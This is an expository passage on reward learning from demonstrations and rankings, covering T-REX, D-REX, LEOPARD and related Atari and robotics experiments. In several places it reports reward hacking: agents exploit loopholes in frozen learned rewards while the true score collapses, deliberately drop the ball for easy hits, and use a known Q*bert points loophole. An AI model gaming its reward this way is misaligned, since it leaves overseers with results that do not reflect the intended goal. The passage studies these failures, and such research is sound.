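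In her case, the robot needs to correct the set of options it considers available to her. If it knows that she can spill only 75% or 100%, the same demonstration raises the log-odds on "none" by $0.25\,\beta_D$. Every spill is then evidence for what she wants, whatever positive value the robot gives $\beta_D$.

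## Demonstrations ranked above the learner's own behaviour

A robot doesn't have to guess what the beginner was able to do if it compares her demonstration only with its own recorded attempts. If it spills the whole cup at first and she spills 75%, it needs to assume only that she did better than it did. This is much weaker than assuming that she did better than everything possible, and it puts only real trajectories in the normaliser. PARED used the same idea to train a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from a language model's own answers. But the robot is supposed to improve, and the assumption may stop being true when it does.

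### Automatic preferences in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried an early version on nine games. Their agent, the program that plays, couldn't see the score. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and training then had five steps:

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations.
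2. It plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. In some runs, the system also pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically labels the demonstration as better.
4. A neural network learns a reward function from the labels, using the Boltzmann model with two options in each normaliser.
5. The agent trains on the learned reward, the annotator compares clips of its new behaviour, and the network learns from the larger set of labels. This step repeats 500 times.

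The demonstrations also affect the agent directly. Throughout training, an imitation term pushes the agent to value the expert's actions above the alternatives.

The researchers compared imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both with automatic labels. The annotator, usually a program that knew the true score, gave between 1,133 and 6,800 labels. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation in every game except Private Eye. Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent with only comparisons made no progress, because it rarely reached anything worth comparing. Automatic labels helped further in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games where exploration is hardest.

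Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They assume that people make 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 take about nine hours. Playing the demonstrations at normal speed took 12 to 84 minutes per game. Scores were compared as a share of the best result in each game. By that measure, the worst game with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons did better than the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The time saved is an estimate, because a program gave most of the labels. Labels from human annotators led to similar scores in most games but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

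Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game in which the expert averaged only 641 points. With the full set of comparisons, the agent scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. In Breakout, automatic labels lowered the score because the expert never used the tactic of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. When the researchers gradually removed the imitation term during training, performance improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

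The learned reward could mislead the agent too. In Pong and Breakout, human annotators favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart gave an easy hit. The researchers also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the true score collapsed. The exploitation didn't persist when the annotator kept comparing new clips, because the labels then covered that behaviour.

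### Learning from bad and worse attempts

A robot can learn from a ranking of poor demonstrations what would be better than all of them. Suppose the beginner makes three attempts, spilling 60%, 75% and 90% of the coffee, and ranks them in that order from best to worst. With $\beta$ = 4, the three pairwise comparisons raise the robot's belief that she wants none spilled from 0.50 to 0.92. The robot can then try to spill less than she did in any of her attempts.

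Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call their version of this T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total over the states in trajectory $\tau$. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(R_\theta(\tau_i) - R_\theta(\tau_j)\big)\Big),$$

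where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks higher. Each term is the negative logarithm of the Boltzmann probability of choosing the higher-ranked trajectory of the pair. The normaliser contains only those two, so nothing in the loss requires the best demonstration to be nearly optimal.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers ranked 12 trajectories from a partly trained agent by true score, which gives 66 comparisons. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled the demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. The method of Ibarz and colleagues started with far better demonstrations but beat the best one in only three of nine games.

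T-REX also failed in some games. It scored nothing in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. These failures are possible because a ranking of demonstrations doesn't determine what would be better than the best one. If the beginner wanted exactly 60% of the coffee spilled, she would rank her three attempts in the same order, and each would be better than the next by the same amount. Whether the robot aims for 60% or for zero depends on which reward functions it considers.

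The rankings needn't be perfect. When online workers ranked the Atari trajectories from videos, between 59% and 88% of their majority judgements matched the true scores, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. For simulated walking robots, the researchers also ranked trajectories by when the agent produced them during training, assuming later ones were better. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings, so it may be possible to learn what someone wants by watching them practise, provided they are improving.

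### Making the demonstrations worse on purpose

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. D-REX trains a policy to imitate them, then runs the policy with a share $\epsilon$ of its actions replaced by random ones, for several values of $\epsilon$. It ranks the less noisy trajectories higher and applies T-REX to the ranking.

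The method assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse. In the paper's simplified proof, each state has one best action, and the imitating policy picks it with probability $q$. If there are many possible actions, the expected number of mistakes in $T$ steps is

$$T\,\big(1 - q(1-\epsilon)\big),$$

which rises steadily with $\epsilon$. With only $|A|$ actions, the number rises only if $q$ is greater than $1/|A|$, meaning that the policy picks the best action more often than chance. Noise would improve the behaviour of someone who reliably did the opposite of what she wanted, and D-REX would then learn the ranking backwards. The proof also counts mistakes without considering how much each one costs.

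Performance did fall almost steadily with noise in the nine tasks the researchers checked, two with simulated robots and seven Atari games. D-REX beat the best demonstration in all of them except Pong. It raised the score by 77% and 418% in the two robot tasks. In Q\*bert it reached 22,544 points, compared with 850, by using a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. These figures, like those for T-REX, come from the best of three training runs as judged by the true score. A designer who didn't know the true reward couldn't choose between runs this way.

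D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three noise levels, D-REX's loss always places the middle trajectory's reward halfway between the other two. If those two had 0% and 100% noise, the middle trajectory would get the same reward whether it had 1% noise or 50%. In their tests, performance instead followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the curve differed between tasks.

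The method estimates this curve from an initial learned reward, then trains a new reward function to match it. In three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. But the initial reward comes from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the same poor demonstrations, so a serious error in that reward could distort the curve.

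### Comparing with a learner that keeps changing

T-REX and D-REX rank a fixed set of trajectories. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader family of methods in which the ranking changes during training. The learner acts, a reward model learns to score the expert's behaviour above the learner's, and the learner then trains on that reward. Several established imitation methods fit this description.

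The new method can also use rankings of other trajectories. In two simulated tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robotic hand, methods that used only observations of an expert failed. The new method learned both tasks when it was also given a small set of other trajectories ranked by their true reward.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that combines comparisons with demonstrations of what to do and what to avoid. LEOPARD represents feedback as partial orderings, which rank some pairs of trajectories and leave others unranked. Each comparison is a separate ordering of two clips. The demonstrations form one ordering, with every positive demonstration above all the agent's trajectories and every negative demonstration below them. If someone has also ranked the demonstrations against each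 other, the ordering includes those rankings.

LEOPARD treats each trajectory in an ordering as a Boltzmann choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it. For trajectory $\tau_i$ in ordering $j$, the probability is

$$P_j(\tau_i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_j\, r(\tau_i)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta_j\, r(\tau_i)\big) + \sum_{\tau_k <_j \tau_i} \exp\big(\beta_j\, r(\tau_k)\big)},$$

and the likelihood multiplies these probabilities over all trajectories and orderings. Suppose a positive demonstration has a reward of 2, the agent's one trajectory has 1 and a negative demonstration has 0, with $\beta$ = 1. The positive demonstration wins against the other two with probability 0.665, and the agent's trajectory wins against the negative demonstration with probability 0.731. The likelihood is their product, 0.486.

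Training minimises the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for rewards that change abruptly from one step to the next. Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the reward function agrees with every ranking in the data. This result holds because each positive demonstration has its own term in the loss. If the loss used only the demonstrations' combined share of the probability, one high-scoring demonstration could make the loss small while the others scored below the agent's trajectories.

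### Sixteen runs of each combination

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks: making a robot run (Half Cheetah and Ant), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and crossing a grid with a penalty for falling off a cliff (Cliff Walking). Programs gave all the feedback. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward or, for demonstrations of what to avoid, on its negative. A simulated annotator made noisy comparisons of the learner's clips. The researchers ran each combination of task, method and feedback with 16 random seeds.

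They compared LEOPARD with two other methods. The first uses DeepIRL, a neural-network form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, to learn a reward from demonstrations, then refines that reward with comparisons. The second, adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), trains on demonstrations and comparisons at the same time. The table shows average final scores when half the feedback budget went to positive demonstrations and half to comparisons, using the best setting for each of the other two methods.

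| Task | LEOPARD | DeepIRL, then comparisons | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD's lead is large in every task, but some of it may come from the rankings among demonstrations, which only LEOPARD could use. With positive demonstrations alone, it led in three tasks, while DeepIRL scored higher in Cliff Walking (849 against 580). The researchers removed three of LEOPARD's 16 runs there as outliers because of very low scores, and none of DeepIRL's, so the full results would favour DeepIRL more.

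They also varied the mix of feedback given to LEOPARD. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and positive | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
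| Positive and negative | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

No mix of feedback was best in every task, and most differences between the top two mixes in each task could be due to chance. The mix of comparisons and positive demonstrations did consistently well. Replacing some of the positive demonstrations with negative ones clearly hurt performance in Half Cheetah and Ant. This doesn't show that negative demonstrations are harmful in themselves, because the researchers kept the total budget roughly constant, so adding one kind of feedback meant using less of the others.

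### When the learner overtakes the demonstrator

LEOPARD ranks positive demonstrations above every trajectory the agent produces, now or later, and keeps all of those trajectories in the ordering. Once the agent does better than the demonstrator, each new trajectory adds a false ranking.

Suppose the beginner gives one demonstration that spills 75% of the coffee, and the robot's first attempt spills all of it. As before, she wants either none or all of it spilled, and $\beta$ = 4. Ranking her demonstration above the robot's attempt leads the robot to believe with probability 0.73 that she wants none spilled, the same as if it knew her real options. The robot therefore tries to spill less, and soon spills only 25%. LEOPARD's rule ranks these better attempts below her demonstration too. Because the robot has spilled only 25%, the normaliser now includes that option, which she never had.

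She can correct this by comparing the robot's attempts. If she says that spilling 25% is better than spilling 100%, her answer adds $4 \times 0.75 = 3$ to the log-odds of "none". The table shows the belief in "none" after zero, one and two such answers.

| Attempts that spill 25% | No answers | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

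A single answer outweighs the outdated ranking after one good attempt, but not after 100, when the robot would go back to spilling coffee. More demonstrations increase the number of answers needed, because each demonstration adds its own term to the likelihood. With five identical demonstrations and 100 good attempts, she would have to give seven answers.

In practice, she could need to give many more answers. LEOPARD compares clips of 16 or 32 steps, taken from trajectories of 250 or 1,000 steps. If a clip showed only a tenth of the difference in spilled coffee, each answer would add 0.3 to the log-odds, and she would need to give 63. LEOPARD also picks recent trajectories more often, and comparing two recent attempts that both spill about 25% would give the robot almost no information about what she wants.

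The two hypotheses in the example force the robot to prefer either less spilling or more, but a more flexible reward function, such as a neural network, could rank 75% first, 25% second and 100% last. That order agrees with both her answers and the outdated ranking, so the loss could fall below $\log 2$, and the proof would then guarantee that the reward function had the wrong order. LEOPARD compares only the agent's own clips, so no answer directly contradicts the ranking of her demonstration above the robot's best attempt. An older attempt that spilled about as much as she did could stand in for the demonstration, but only if it came up in a comparison.

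Brown and colleagues made an exception for negative demonstrations, which show behaviour to avoid. In Cliff Walking, an agent can easily do as badly as a negative demonstration, so they stopped ranking the agent's trajectories above the negative demonstrations. They still ranked both below the positive demonstrations. They made no similar exception for agents that outperform positive demonstrations. This probably mattered little in their experiments, because the positive demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

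Sikchi and colleagues prove that when training succeeds, the learner can't do much worse or much better than the expert. They note that adding other rankings can loosen this limit. That is a possible drawback for them, since they want to match the expert, but a learner meant to surpass a poor demonstrator would need the looser limit.

The researchers also tested a change of goal. A simulated hopping robot learned from demonstrations of hopping forwards, then backwards. A version that ranked the expert above only the robot's current behaviour adapted faster than one that kept all earlier rankings and had to unlearn them. When the researchers instead made the robot 20% heavier, the version with the full history adapted faster. Discarding old rankings wouldn't solve the beginner's problem, because the false rankings are the newest.

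A safer rule would rank demonstrations only above the learner's early behaviour, as the automatic labels in Atari did. Those labels used clips from the initial agent, so they didn't become less accurate as the agent improved. The imitation term applied throughout training, and gradually removing it helped in Enduro but did harm in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A designer who doesn't know the reward can't easily tell when the learner has overtaken the demonstrator. The robot could ask the beginner to compare her demonstration with its latest attempt, as DemPref does when it includes the demonstration in its questions. If she prefers the robot's attempt, the robot should stop ranking her demonstration above similar attempts.
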